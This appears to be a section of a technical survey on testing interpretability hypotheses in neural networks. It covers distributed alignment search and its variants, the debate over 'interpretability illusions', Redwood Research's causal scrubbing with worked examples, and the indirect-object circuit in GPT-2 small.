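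In the third row, randomly chosen neurons also receive a certificate of at least 0.90, because the bound removes doubt about the size of the score but doesn't change what the score means. Asiaee distinguishes estimating a quantity from identifying the right causal structure, and claims only to do the first.

Samplers that deliberately search for failures find them faster but can need more tests to certify the score. For the most variable neurons, a sampler that favoured influential neurons needed 131 tests instead of 64. A separate correction applies when researchers scan many components and report the best one. The simplest one divides the permitted error probability among the components, which for the 144 heads of GPT-2 small lowers it from 5% to about 0.035% per head.

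## Distributed alignment search

Interchange interventions test an alignment that someone has already proposed. The number of possible groups of neurons grows exponentially with the size of a layer, and a variable may instead lie along a direction that many neurons share. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses gradient descent to find the directions that carry a given high-level variable.

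### A network rotated by 20 degrees

The small network with inputs p and q illustrates the problem. Its middle layer holds the point (p, q) rotated by 20 degrees, since 0.94 is the cosine of 20° and 0.34 is its sine. Suppose we guess that h1 carries p. When we swap in the source's p, the algorithm answers "true" if that p and the base's q are both 1. Patching h1 gives the same answer as the algorithm for 15 of the 16 pairs of base and source, and fails only in the case worked through earlier, where the base is (0, 1) and the source is (1, 1).

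One failure refutes exact abstraction under this alignment, although 15 out of 16 looks respectable. (A patch that changed nothing would score 12.) The network has the right structure, and we looked for it along the wrong axis. If we patch the rotated coordinate that equals p, all 16 answers are right. The same test works for any direction in the plane of h1 and h2:

| Angle between the patched direction and the h1 axis | Pairs with the right answer |
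|---|---|
| 0° (h1 itself) | 15 of 16 |
| 10° | 15 |
| 20° | 16 |
| 30° | 14 |
| 45° | 12 |

At 45 degrees the patch replaces the sum h1 + h2, which determines the output, so the network gives the answer for the source input. Every angle between about 14 and 23 degrees gets a perfect score, so a perfect score locates the direction only roughly.

### How the search works

In a layer with thousands of neurons nobody can try all the angles, so DAS learns the rotation. A researcher chooses a layer, a token position and a number k of coordinates for the variable. Training then repeats these steps:

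1. Run the network on a base and on a source, and record the chosen layer's activations in each run.
2. Multiply both sets of activations by a rotation matrix R.
3. Replace the first k rotated coordinates of the base with those of the source.
4. Rotate back and let the rest of the network run on the base.
5. Run the algorithm on the same base and source, swap the paired variable, and note its answer.
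6. Adjust R by gradient descent so that the network's answer moves towards the algorithm's.

The network's weights stay frozen throughout, and R is the only thing that changes. If R_k stands for the first k rows of R, steps 2 to 4 amount to

h_new = h_base + R_kᵀ(R_k h_source − R_k h_base)

Here R_k h reads off the k coordinates, and multiplying by the transpose R_kᵀ writes the difference back into the neurons. The quantity that training minimises is

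loss(R) = Σ CE(network(base ← source), algorithm(base ← source))

where the sum runs over pairs of base and source. CE, the cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the patched network gives to the algorithm's answer. It is 0.11 if that probability is 90%, 0.69 if it is 50% and 2.30 if it is 10%. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) only counts matches, so it gives gradient descent no slope to follow, whereas the loss rewards every small improvement.

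DAS aligns two variables at once by giving each its own block of coordinates and taking each block's values from a different source. The remaining coordinates keep their base values. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes the remaining coordinates as an extra subspace for activity that does not affect behaviour, although in practice they may also hold information that the network uses for other purposes.

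A rotation is a simple case of the bijective translation defined earlier. It preserves lengths and angles, and its inverse is its transpose. Geiger and colleagues note that any invertible, differentiable map would work in principle, but by Sutter and colleagues' proof a match means little if the map can be arbitrarily complicated.

### What it found in the first experiments

Geiger and colleagues first applied DAS to networks that solve hierarchical equality, using the three candidate algorithms introduced earlier. The table gives the IIA for a network with 16 neurons per layer and 8 coordinates per variable.

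| Candidate algorithm | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Best groups of neurons, layer 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both equalities | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Left equality only | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| Copy of the first argument | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.50 |

The last column comes from a search over groups of neighbouring neurons. A rotation of the same layer gave a perfect match, but a researcher relying on that search alone would have concluded that the network did not compute the equalities. Two coordinates per variable were enough for a score of 0.97. In the second and third layers the scores fall to around chance, presumably because the network has by then combined the two equalities into its answer.

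These scores are the best of three runs, and they measure fit on the same data used to train the rotation. Overfitting is a smaller worry here than in a language model, because there are only two possible answers and the layer has only 16 neurons, but the scores don't show how well the rotation fits new inputs.

Geiger and colleagues also tested whether the left-equality subspace encodes equality itself or only the two objects, which a network could store side by side and compare later. They froze the first rotation and trained a second one inside the subspace to find a part that carried the identity of the first object. The second rotation scored 0.51, no better than chance, so this network seems to represent the relation separately from the objects.

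The same test gave the opposite result for BERT on the language inference task, where the algorithm stores which of two words is more general. DAS found a perfect match in layer 9 for an algorithm with one variable for the word relation and another for negation, using 256 coordinates for each. But the subspace for the word relation split almost perfectly (0.98) into parts that carried the identities of the words. What looked like a relation was a pair of words. The IIA alone could not have shown this, because swapping both words also swaps the relation between them. (The scores printed for the search over neurons are identical for the two tasks in all nine cells, which looks like a copying error. BERT's other neuron-based scores are about 0.50.)

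To test whether DAS could find structure in any network, Geiger and colleagues trained rotations on random networks that performed at chance. With small hidden layers, DAS could not raise the IIA. The IIA rose as the hidden layer grew to many times the size of the 16-number input, because a large random network contains many mechanisms and some of them happen to push the answer in the right direction. This matters for language models because their layers are large.

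### Boundless DAS and the price of an item

Choosing k is laborious in a large model, because a thorough search over a layer of 1,024 activations would mean training a rotation for every k from 1 to 1,024. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, made k learnable. Their method, Boundless DAS, arranges the rotated coordinates in a sequence and learns where each variable's block starts and stops. During training the edges of a block are soft, so a coordinate near an edge takes a mixture of its base and source values. The edges sharpen as training goes on, and for the final evaluation every coordinate is either inside a block or outside it.

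They applied it to Alpaca, a version of Meta's LLaMA with 7 billion parameters and training to follow instructions. The prompt told the model to say yes only if an item cost between two given amounts, such as 1.30 and 8.55 dollars, and then gave a price. Alpaca was right 85% of the time. Four candidate algorithms solve the task perfectly:

| Candidate algorithm | What the intermediate variables store | Best IIA | IIA with a random rotation |
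|---|---|---|---|
| Left boundary | whether the price is above the lower limit | 0.90 | about 0.50 |
| Both boundaries | that, and whether it is below the upper limit | 0.86 | about 0.50 |
| Midpoint distance | the midpoint between the limits | 0.70 | about 0.60 |
| Bracket identity | the pair of limits | 0.72 | about 0.60 |

Suppose the base has limits of 2 and 6 dollars and a price of 1, and the source has limits of 3 and 7 and a price of 9. Both answers are "no". The source's price is above its lower limit, so if we insert that fact into the base, both of the base's checks succeed and the answer should become "yes". Alpaca's answers followed predictions of this kind about as often as it solved the task in the first place. (The IIA can exceed the task accuracy because a patch sometimes puts the model into a better state than it had reached by itself.)

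Each figure is the best result over seven layers and many token positions, which inflates the score of every candidate algorithm. The midpoint and bracket algorithms had the same advantage and still did much worse. The layer-by-layer pattern also makes sense. The boundary checks appear at about layer 10, shortly after the price, disappear over the next few tokens and reappear at the final token, where the model answers. Each variable needed only 5–10% of the coordinates.

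The strongest evidence comes from testing the rotation on prompts it wasn't trained on. Wu and colleagues trained one on limits of 5.49 and 8.49 dollars, and it worked as well for limits of 2.51 and 5.51 (an IIA of 0.95 against 0.94). The IIA was 0.83 when they added irrelevant text before the instruction, and also when they asked for "True" and "False" instead of "yes" and "no". In a LLaMA model with random weights, the search scored up to 69%, about the same as always predicting the most common answer (66%). That score fell to zero in every transfer test, so testing only on the training prompts would have made the random model look partly successful.

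Both boundary algorithms fit, and DAS does not distinguish between them, since the left-boundary algorithm differs from the other only in leaving one check until the last step. A low score does not refute a candidate either. The network may represent a variable in a way that no rotation isolates, or nobody may have thought of the right algorithm.

### HyperDAS

Boundless DAS still needs a separate search for each position. *HyperDAS* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2025) trains a second transformer, a hypernetwork, to do the searching. The hypernetwork takes a description such as "the country of a city" and the studied model's activations on the base and the source. It picks the tokens to patch and produces the directions to patch along. Given the base "Vienna is in" and the source "I love Paris", it should find the part of the "Vienna" activations that stores the country and replace it with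 the corresponding part from "Paris", so that the model continues with "France".

Sun and colleagues tested it on Llama 3 8B with RAVEL, a benchmark of facts about cities, Nobel laureates, occupations, physical objects and verbs. A good patch must change the attribute it targets and nothing else. If the base prompt is about Einstein's field and the source prompt is about Marie Curie, patching the field should change the answer from physics to chemistry, but patching the year of birth should leave it as physics. The score is the average of the success rates on these two requirements.

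| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Earlier version of DAS, always patching the entity's last token | 76.0 |
| HyperDAS, one hypernetwork for each of the five domains | 84.7 |
| HyperDAS, one hypernetwork for all domains | 80.7 |
| HyperDAS, one for each domain, with reading and writing treated alike | 76.9 |
| HyperDAS, one for all domains, with reading and writing treated alike | 54.8 |

The gain required about 2.4 times as much computation per training pass. The last two rows matter because, if a model stores a city's country in one place, we should be able to both read it and write it there. When reading and writing positions could differ, the hypernetwork nearly always read from the last token of three-token city names and wrote to the second. Requiring it to treat reading and writing alike removed most of the average gain, but that drop came almost entirely from the verbs, and the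 stricter version did slightly better for cities. It is therefore hard to say how much of the improvement reflects where Llama stores its facts and how much reflects an effective way of inserting them.

Sun and colleagues worry that a powerful search can learn to steer the model instead of describing it, and they found several ways for that to happen. If the hypernetwork had access to the part of the base prompt that specifies the queried attribute, it could learn to patch a useful location when that attribute matched the target and do nothing otherwise. This would score well without finding the attribute, so they hid that part of the prompt. They also added a penalty that pushed the hypernetwork to pair each source token with a single base token. In one comparison, versions with no penalty, a moderate penalty and an excessive penalty all reached about 94% when they could use weighted mixtures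 of tokens, but only the moderate version kept working under the strict pairing. Without the penalty, the hypernetwork tended to copy the last token of the source's entity into most of the base's tokens, and with an excessive penalty it blended all the activations together.

### A patch that opens a new pathway

DAS rewards any direction that makes the patched network give the algorithm's answer. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) argued in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that such a direction can exist in a part of the network that plays no role in the task.

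A two-dimensional example shows how. Suppose an activation has coordinates (u, w). The first coordinate, u, has no effect on the rest of the network, so it is causally disconnected. The second, w, does have an effect, but it is always 0 on ordinary inputs. Makelov and colleagues call such a direction dormant. If u is −1 on the base input and 1 on the source input, their activations are (−1, 0) and (1, 0).

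- Patching u gives (1, 0). Nothing happens downstream, because the network ignores u.
- Patching w gives (−1, 0), the original activation, because w is the same in both runs.
- Patching the diagonal direction v = (1, 1)/√2 does change something. The source's coordinate along v exceeds the base's by 2/√2 = √2, and adding √2 × v to the base gives (0, 1).

Now w is 1, and the output changes. The patch turned the difference in u between the inputs into a change in w. Patching u or w alone would not change the output, because u has no effect on it and w is the same for both inputs. Patching along a direction at an angle θ to the u axis changes w by 2 × cos θ × sin θ = sin 2θ, which is largest at 45 degrees, so a search for the strongest effect will settle on an equal mixture of u and w.

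Makelov and colleagues also built a network with three hidden units, which takes a number x and returns it:

h1 = x, h2 = 0, h3 = x

output = 2·h2 + h3

The signal evidently passes through h3. If the base is 1 and the source is 5, patching h3 gives (1, 0, 5) and the output 5. But patching along (1, 1, 0)/√2 gives (3, 2, 1), and the output is again 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. Patching along any unit vector (a, b, c) with (a + c)(2b + c) = 1 makes the network return the source's number, so DAS could return any of these directions with a perfect score.

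In GPT-2 small, each MLP layer expands to 3,072 neurons and then projects down to the 768 dimensions of the residual stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the neurons' activity have no effect on later computation. In the indirect object identification task, some attention heads write the position of the repeated name into the residual stream, and later heads use it to copy the other name. Makelov and colleagues trained DAS to find a representation of that position in the MLP of layer 8, which sits between the two sets of heads, and in the residual stream after it. They measured what percentage of the score gap between the right and the wrong name each patch removed. Above 100%, the model on average prefers the wrong name, which is the intended effect of the patch.

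| What they patched | Score gap lost | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| MLP, all neurons | −8% | 0.0% |
| MLP, direction from DAS | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Residual stream, all of it | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Residual stream, direction from DAS | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Although the MLP as a whole contributes nothing useful, one direction inside it removes nearly half of the gap, and most of this effect depends on a component that the rest of the network cannot read. No part of the residual stream is disconnected from everything later, so there the disconnected part means what the three name mover heads cannot read. The DAS direction in the residual stream hardly needs this part. It also points nearly the same way as the direction to which those heads are most sensitive, with a cosine similarity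 of 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. DAS therefore found a faithful direction in the residual stream and a suspicious one in the MLP.

In the most telling check, the researchers replaced the MLP's weights with random matrices and still found a direction with a strong effect, even stronger than the original. Finding such a direction is therefore not evidence of what the layer has learned, since one exists even when the weights are random.

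Makelov and colleagues used the same idea to explain why Meng and colleagues' method for editing facts works even in layers that do not seem to store the fact. The method adjusts the output weights of one MLP layer. In layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, these edits closely resembled an intervention on one direction, and the intervention stopped working when Makelov and colleagues removed the direction's disconnected part. An edit can therefore succeed by activating a dormant pathway. This result is an illusion if a researcher takes it as evidence that the layer stored the fact, but not if the aim is only to change the fact.

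### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They consider these directions facts about the network that a good method should find.

The reply first argues that the test for illusions also rejects good directions. In the three-unit network, it splits the h3 direction into a part that doesn't affect the output, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and the rest, (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching from input 5 into input 1 along the rest gives an output of only 1.8, a fifth of the way, so by this test h3 is an illusion too. But the rest has a length of about 0.45, and the formula for patching a direction assumes a length of 1. After rescaling, the output is 5, the full effect. (A footnote in the reply says that rescaling would make the loss larger, but by this arithmetic the loss gets smaller.) Rescaling doesn't quite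 save the test, because the diagonal direction also gives 5 after the same treatment. The output of this network depends on only one direction in the hidden layer, so the test cannot tell any two candidates apart there.

A better argument concerns the choice of axes. If we describe the first two units by their scaled sum and difference, (h1 + h2)/√2 and (h1 − h2)/√2, the output of the three-unit network becomes

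√2 × (sum) − √2 × (difference) + h3 = x − x + x

The network now contains three copies of x, two of which cancel. Patching the sum changes the first copy and patching h3 changes the last, and either patch makes the output equal the source's number. Described this way, the diagonal direction is as real as h3, and there is no mathematical reason to prefer the original axes.

Wu and colleagues also dispute the experiments. They would count a direction that flips 4.2% of the answers, in a model that is right more than 90% of the time, as a failure to find anything. They distrust the score gap because it can halve without any change in behaviour, for example when the probability of the right name falls from 50.5% to 50.25%. GPT-2's average preference for the right name is much stronger than that, about 33 to 1, and losing 46.7% of the gap would reduce it to roughly 6 to 1. Makelov and colleagues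 point out that a few components with effects of that size would together change the answer.

The objection is stronger against the experiments on facts, where Makelov and colleagues trained a direction on a single pair of facts and evaluated it on the same pair. This can only confirm the algorithm "give the source's answer", which many directions would satisfy. The objection does not apply to their experiments on names, where they tested on new names, objects and sentence templates.

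Makelov and colleagues admit that they have no definition of a true explanation, which they would need in order to call another one illusory. They accept that their three-unit example looks different in rotated axes, and that they cannot rule out pairs of subspaces in GPT-2 that really do cancel each other. They find this unlikely because the directions would exist between almost any two communicating components, and it would be surprising if every MLP in between took part. Their case therefore depends on treating MLPs and attention heads as meaningful units. Wu and colleagues agree that such directions will be common, accept that IIA has limits, welcome other measures, and say the criticism deepened their understanding of DAS.

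They also repeated the search on GPT-2 and got nearly the same scores, with an IIA of about 70% in the residual stream after layer 8 and 4% in the MLP. Directions in single attention heads of that layer scored 0%, even though earlier work had identified two of those heads as carrying the name's position. Only many heads together gave a good match.

The dispute is partly about what the word "uses" means. A dormant pathway belongs in an explanation of how to control a network. But if the aim is to explain how the network reaches its answers on ordinary inputs, the random-weights result seems to settle the matter for the MLP in favour of Makelov and colleagues. Their experiments are less convincing as a warning about DAS as its inventors use it, because a researcher who demanded a high IIA on new examples would have rejected the MLP direction and could not have relied on the directions found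 for single facts.

### Activations the network never produces

Wu and colleagues say that interchange interventions, by construction, only produce activations that some input also produces. That is true for patching a whole layer, but false in general for patching a direction. In the three-unit network, every input gives an activation of the form (x, 0, x), but the diagonal patch gives (3, 2, 1). Even the undisputed patch on h3 gives (1, 0, 5).

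The diagonal patch is the more worrying departure, because it sets h2 to 2, although h2 is 0 on every input. After the patch on h3, h2 and h3 have the values they would have on the input 5, and only h1, which affects nothing, differs. Distance from the line of ordinary activations would not alone reveal which patch is worse, since (3, 2, 1) is closer to that line than (1, 0, 5) is.

The network with p and q has no such problem once the rotation is right. Any combination of the source's p and the base's q matches one of the four ordinary inputs, so the patched activation always occurs naturally. Patching h1 alone can produce (0.60, 0.94), which no input gives. In a larger network, even a good rotation may create combinations that don't occur naturally. If we make the left equality true in a run on (A, B, C, C), the other coordinates may still carry traces of A and B, which are different objects,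 and later layers would then receive contradictory information. How much this matters depends on whether those layers use the traces.

The departure is visible in GPT-2. Before the patch, the layer-8 MLP's output along the direction that the name mover heads read differed only weakly between prompts with the repeated name first and prompts with it second. After the patch on the DAS direction, it differed strongly and with the opposite sign, so the later heads were responding to a signal that this layer does not normally produce.

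Makelov and colleagues recommend running searches like DAS on the residual stream, because all information about a position that an earlier layer passes to a later one must go through it. No route bypasses the patch, so there is none for a dormant pathway to imitate. They also advise checking a direction by means other than its effect on the answer, such as finding which components write to it and which read from it.

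## Causal scrubbing

Interchange interventions test one or two variables at a time and leave alone everything the algorithm does not mention. In *Causal Scrubbing* (2022), the AI safety organisation Redwood Research proposed a test of a whole explanation, including its claims about what does not matter. If an explanation is true, certain changes to the network's activations should not affect its answer, whereas interchange interventions often should. Causal scrubbing makes as many of these supposedly harmless changes as possible at once and measures how much worse the network performs.

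### What a hypothesis allows

A hypothesis in causal scrubbing consists of a graph of the network's computations, a smaller graph of intelligible variables (the interpretation), and a correspondence that pairs each node of the interpretation with a node of the network. Researchers can redraw the network's graph, for example by splitting a sum into its terms, as long as it still computes the same function.

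Suppose a network takes two digits, a and b, and outputs whether their sum is odd or even. The hypothesis is that neuron A carries only the parity of a (odd or even), neuron B carries only the parity of b, and neuron D combines them into the parity of the sum. If this is right and a is 7, we can replace A's activation with the one it has when a is 1, 3, 5 or 9, and the answer will stay the same. The hypothesis determines which inputs are interchangeable at A, so we do not need to know which activation stands for "odd". It also implies that A does not depend on b, so the replacement activation can come from an input with any value of b.

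If we claimed instead that A encodes only whether a is 5 or more, we would replace a 7 with a digit drawn from 5 to 9. Over all ten digits, the replacement would have the same parity as the original 52% of the time, so a perfect network's accuracy would fall to 52%, barely above chance.

In *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, a draft of the same work, Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues note that ordinary ablations suit claims about which components matter, but not claims about what information each one processes. Swapping A's activations among odd digits does test such a claim, but only for information the rest of the network uses. A neuron that stored the whole digit would also pass if D responded only to the digit's parity.

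### The algorithm

The algorithm starts at the output and works back towards the inputs. For the network with two digits, one run might go like this:

1. Draw a reference input, say (7, 4). The sum is 11, so the correct answer is "odd".
2. The output depends on D. Draw any input with an odd sum, say (2, 9).
3. D depends on A and B. For A, draw an input whose first digit is even, like the 2 in (2, 9), say (6, 1). For B, draw one whose second digit is odd, like the 9, say (3, 5).
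4. A takes its first digit, 6, from the input drawn for it. Its second digit should not matter, so take that from a random input, say 0. In the same way, B gets 5 as its second digit and a random first digit, say 1.
5. Compute A from (6, 0) and B from (1, 5), let D and the output follow, and compare the answer with "odd".

The digits 7 and 4 never reach the network, because the reference input supplies only the correct answer.

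In step 5 the first digit is 6 for A and 1 for B, which cannot happen in the ordinary network, where both neurons receive the same input. The algorithm therefore gives each path its own copy of the input, as path patching does, which unrolls the network into a tree. Otherwise, scrambling the first digit for B would also scramble it for A, which depends on it. However, the algorithm visits a node once for every path from it to the output, so in the worst case the running time grows exponentially with the size of the interpretation.

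Causal scrubbing replaces all the unimportant inputs to a node with the values they take on the same random model input. Otherwise the result would depend on whether an attention layer was drawn as one node or as eight separate heads. One of the method's developers later concluded that a simpler method would not have been enough, because giving a whole explanation a single score requires making all the replacements at once.

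### Loss recovered

Redwood Research reports the result as the percentage of loss recovered:

loss recovered = (L_baseline − L_scrubbed) / (L_baseline − L_network)

L_network is the average loss of the untouched network, L_scrubbed is its loss after the scrub, and L_baseline is the loss under a hypothesis that explains nothing. One way to get the baseline is to shuffle the correct answers among the inputs. If the baseline is 4.30, the untouched network's loss is 0.0003 and the scrubbed loss is 0.52, the score is (4.30 − 0.52)/(4.30 − 0.0003), or about 88%. The score can be negative or exceed 100%, so it is not a true fraction.

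### Why resample

Redwood Research takes the claim that a component "doesn't matter" to mean that its activations carry no information relevant to the task, although the network may still rely on their usual size and spread. Replacing the activations with enormous numbers would test the stronger claim that the network never reads the component, and in practice this would wreck the network. Causal scrubbing instead replaces them with activations from another random input, which keeps the usual size and spread and breaks only the connection with the current input.

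Zero and mean ablation instead test a slightly different network, and their effect on performance can be accidental. Suppose a network that estimates prices gives higher estimates when an irrelevant component is set to its mean. Mean ablation will then appear to hurt performance on data where the network's estimates are usually too high, and to improve it where they are usually too low.

Ablating a component to a constant can also hide its importance. Dropout sets random activations to zero during training, so a network trained with it might normally rely on modules M1 and M2 but fall back on M3 when M2 is zero. Setting M2 to zero would then trigger the fallback and make M2 look useless. If we instead gave M2 its value from another input, the network would not fall back on M3, and performance would drop as it should.

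Causal scrubbing's resampling still combines activations that never occur together. In the parentheses experiments, the test of the most detailed hypothesis combined activations from up to 51 different inputs in one run, so some of the lost performance may come from states that the network normally never enters.

### A network that checks parentheses

The researchers tested the method on a network they had already studied by hand. It is a transformer with three layers of two attention heads each, and it classifies strings of up to 40 parentheses as balanced or unbalanced. On randomly generated strings it is right 99.99% of the time. A string is balanced if it passes two tests:

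- Count test: it has as many open parentheses as closed ones.
- Depth test: as we read from right to left, the open parentheses never outnumber the closed ones.

The string "())(" passes the count test but fails the depth test at its last character.

In their initial hypothesis, one head in the second layer and one in the third pass the result of the count test to the output, and the other head in the third layer passes on the result of the depth test. This hypothesis recovered 88% of the loss. Their earlier analysis had suggested that the count heads also respond to whether the string starts with an open parenthesis, and adding this condition raised the score to 93%. They could not have told from the 88% score alone that the initial hypothesis was missing something.

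They then made the hypothesis more specific by stating where the heads get their information.

| Hypothesis | Loss | Loss recovered | Strings classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched network | 0.0003 | 100% | 100% |
| Heads carry the count and depth tests | 0.52 | 88% | 88% |
| Count test also requires an open parenthesis at the start | 0.30 | 93% | 91% |
| That, plus the source of the count heads' information | 0.55 | 88% | 87% |
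| Third row, plus the depth test at each position | 0.97 | 77% | 85% |
| The same, with a corrected depth rule | 0.68 | 84% | 88% |
| Sources for both tests | 1.22 | 72% | 82% |
| Correct answers shuffled | 4.30 | 0% | 61% |

According to the fourth row's hypothesis, the count heads read the first parenthesis and the output of a first-layer head, which records the proportion of open parentheses. When the researchers replaced that head's output with one from a random string, they still recovered 84%, so only a four-point gain supports the claim that the head carries the count.

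For the depth test, they claimed that the third-layer head reads from each position whether the test fails there, so they could take each position's activations from a different string. The score fell to 77%. They had assumed that the first-layer head attends only to the current and later positions, but it also attends somewhat to earlier ones. Correcting this raised the score to 84%.

Redwood Research calls the combined claims reasonably but not completely accurate. They look better when judged by the percentage of loss recovered than by the loss itself. About 74% of the strings are unbalanced, and a rule that ignores the string and always gives "unbalanced" a 74% chance has a loss of 0.57, less than half the scrubbed network's final loss of 1.22. That rule would recover 87% of the loss. The researchers replied that the scrubbed network stays very confident, so each mistake adds a lot to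 the loss, and that they would expect it to beat the constant rule if its confidence were rescaled. This is plausible, since it classifies 82% of strings correctly and the constant rule only 74%. But the shuffled baseline's loss is so high that even a high percentage recovered can be weak evidence for the claims.

### Induction heads

*Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* tests a language model with two layers of eight attention heads and no MLPs. Two heads in its second layer are induction heads, which help the model complete "Mrs. Durs" with "ley" if "Mr. Dursley" appeared earlier in the text.

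The researchers chose texts ending in a token after which such repetition is often a good guess. The model's loss on these texts was 0.160, and it rose to 0.213 when the induction heads received a different text. Loss recovered here is the share of this gap that a hypothesis closes, so the scores are not comparable with those for parentheses.

An attention head compares a query from the current position with a key from each earlier position, and it copies a value from the positions that match. In the standard account of induction, the query and value come straight from the token embeddings, and the key comes from a first-layer head that passes on the previous token. The table shows the score after scrubbing the query, key and value separately and all together.

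| Hypothesis | Query | Key | Value | All together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Adds the average effect of all first-layer heads | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Query and key use the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Leaves four first-layer heads intact | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| Describes three of those heads simply | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |
| Adds exceptions for the previous-token head | 97% | 94% | 97% | 89% |

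The standard account's score of 35% agrees with the path-patching experiments by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, in which the account also explained only a minority of the effect. The score did not surprise the researchers, and when they asked some of the people who had written about induction heads to guess it, the guesses were roughly right.

Each refinement let through information that the previous hypothesis had scrubbed away. First-layer heads often attend partly to the current position, which alters a token's representation in a predictable way, so the researchers kept the average effect. They then suspected that induction heads respond more strongly when several tokens match, as " D" and "urs" both do in "Dursley", and allowed keys and queries to depend on the last three tokens.

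The next problem was three first-layer heads that attend to every copy of the current token. Their attention varies so much between texts that an average describes it badly. Leaving these heads and the previous-token head unscrubbed brought the score to 91% but left them unexplained. In the first layer, attending to an identical token gives the same result as attending to the current one, so the researchers treated the three heads as if they attended only to the current token, and the score was 86%. They then found that the previous-token head behaves unusually near certain quotation marks, after "a" or "an", and at "to" or a full stop. A crude rule for these cases raised the score to 89%.

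These hypotheses mainly specify which paths through the network matter. The interpretation is the network itself with the unimportant connections removed. The 89% score therefore supports a claim about where information flows, but it is not evidence for a short algorithm in variables people can understand.

### How a wrong hypothesis can pass

Redwood Research acknowledges that causal scrubbing does not always reject a hypothesis that is false or incomplete in an important way. If two features always occur together in the data, the test cannot tell them apart, because they make the same inputs interchangeable. The count test with and without the opening parenthesis is a milder case, because the two versions agree on most strings.

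A vague hypothesis can also score as well as a specific one. In the network with two digits, the claim that A carries the digit itself scores 100%, because it permits no swaps between different digits. The claim that everything matters scores 100% for any network. A hypothesis that one part of a network sorts a list can pass no matter which sorting method that part uses, unless the interpretation breaks the method into steps. A reader suggested adding interventions that should change the behaviour, such as giving A an even digit in place of an odd one. The reply was that this might be a good idea, but such a test could put the network in an unusual state and fail even if the hypothesis was correct.

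Errors can cancel out, too. Suppose a network should add three digits and a final number that is either 1 or −1. It adds them correctly and then adds 2, so its error is always 2. A false hypothesis claims that it ignores the final number, so the scrub replaces that number with a random one:

| Final number in the reference input | Final number after the scrub | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
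| −1 | −1 | 2 |
| 1 | −1 | 0 |
| −1 | 1 | 4 |

The four cases are equally likely, so the average error is still 2 and the false hypothesis recovers 100% of the loss. Checking the errors one input at a time would reveal the problem. The researchers preferred the average because they wanted to explain a network's overall performance without also explaining its random noise. But a part of the network that looks like noise on one set of inputs may matter on another.

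Cancellation also makes incomplete hypotheses look good. In indirect object identification, some heads lower the correct name's score. Scrubbing them removes that effect, which can make up for errors elsewhere in the hypothesis.

Making a hypothesis more specific can raise its score for the wrong reason. When the researchers split the depth head's input at each position into several terms and drew each term from a different string, the score rose from 77% to 84%. They concluded that the gain was not legitimate. Strings that pass the depth test at a position can still contain some evidence of imbalance there, and mixing terms from different strings diluted that evidence.

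To deal with these problems, Redwood Research proposes letting an adversary make the hypothesis more specific in whatever way changes the score most. In the depth example, the adversary could require all the terms to come from the same string, which brings the score back to 77%. The researchers regard any explanation as an argument that a later argument can overturn.

Other limits come from the data. The test swaps activations only when the interpretation assigns exactly the same value to both inputs, so it cannot treat two nearly equal temperatures as interchangeable. If only one text in the dataset has a certain combination of names at certain positions, that text has no match to swap activations with. The score also depends on which inputs are tested. In the induction study, the hypotheses recovered less of the loss on all tokens than on the selected ones.

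### What became of it

A few months after publication, co-author Buck Shlegeris wrote in a comment on Redwood Research's post that he most regretted thinking he knew how to interpret the scores. He would have been inclined to accept an explanation that scored 95% as basically correct, but he did not know whether a much lower score meant that an explanation was mostly right or useless. He suggested using the score to search for explanations and then judging them by whether they help with a practical task, such as constructing inputs that fool the network.

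In a later review, he described the main contribution as negative results about interpretability. The team also got mediocre results on indirect object identification, and it stopped working on interpretability a few months after publishing. He thinks few others adopted the method because it is tedious to implement and makes explanations look bad, which he attributes to flaws in the explanations themselves. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, had worried from the start that the method might be too strict about what counts as a real circuit.

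Another researcher replied to the review that the method had worked reasonably well on very small models. For example, an explanation of how a network does modular addition (which wraps around, as on a clock) had held up well when he scrubbed it. Tests for larger models have been less demanding. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) applies statistical tests to six published circuits to check how well each circuit preserves the model's behaviour, how localised that behaviour is, and whether the circuit contains unnecessary parts.

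## Faithfulness, completeness and minimality of circuits

Causal scrubbing tests claims about what each part of a network computes. A circuit can also be proposed with the weaker claim that certain components and connections produce a behaviour. A simple test of this claim is to disable everything else and see whether the behaviour survives. In 2022 Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria for such claims and applied them to their own circuit for indirect object identification in GPT-2 small.

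### The indirect-object circuit

The circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, each at particular token positions. The table shows what these heads do when the model is given "Juana and Kristi found a mango. Kristi gave it to", which it should complete with "Juana".

| Class | Heads | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token heads | 3 | At the second "Kristi", attend to the first one and record its position |
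| Previous token heads | 2 | Mark the token after the first "Kristi" with the name before it |
| Induction heads | 4 | At the second "Kristi", use that mark to find the first one |
| Inhibition heads | 4 | At the last token, steer the name movers away from "Kristi" |
| Name movers | 3 | Attend to "Juana" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name movers | 2 | Attend to "Juana" and lower its score |
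| Backup name movers | 8 | Take over the copying if the name movers fail |

The inhibition heads pass on both the repeated name and its position. Wang and colleagues patched in these heads' outputs from sentences in which one or both pieces of information had changed. They then measured the logit difference, which is the correct name's score minus the other name's score before the model converts scores into probabilities. It came to roughly

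2.31 × position + 0.99 × name

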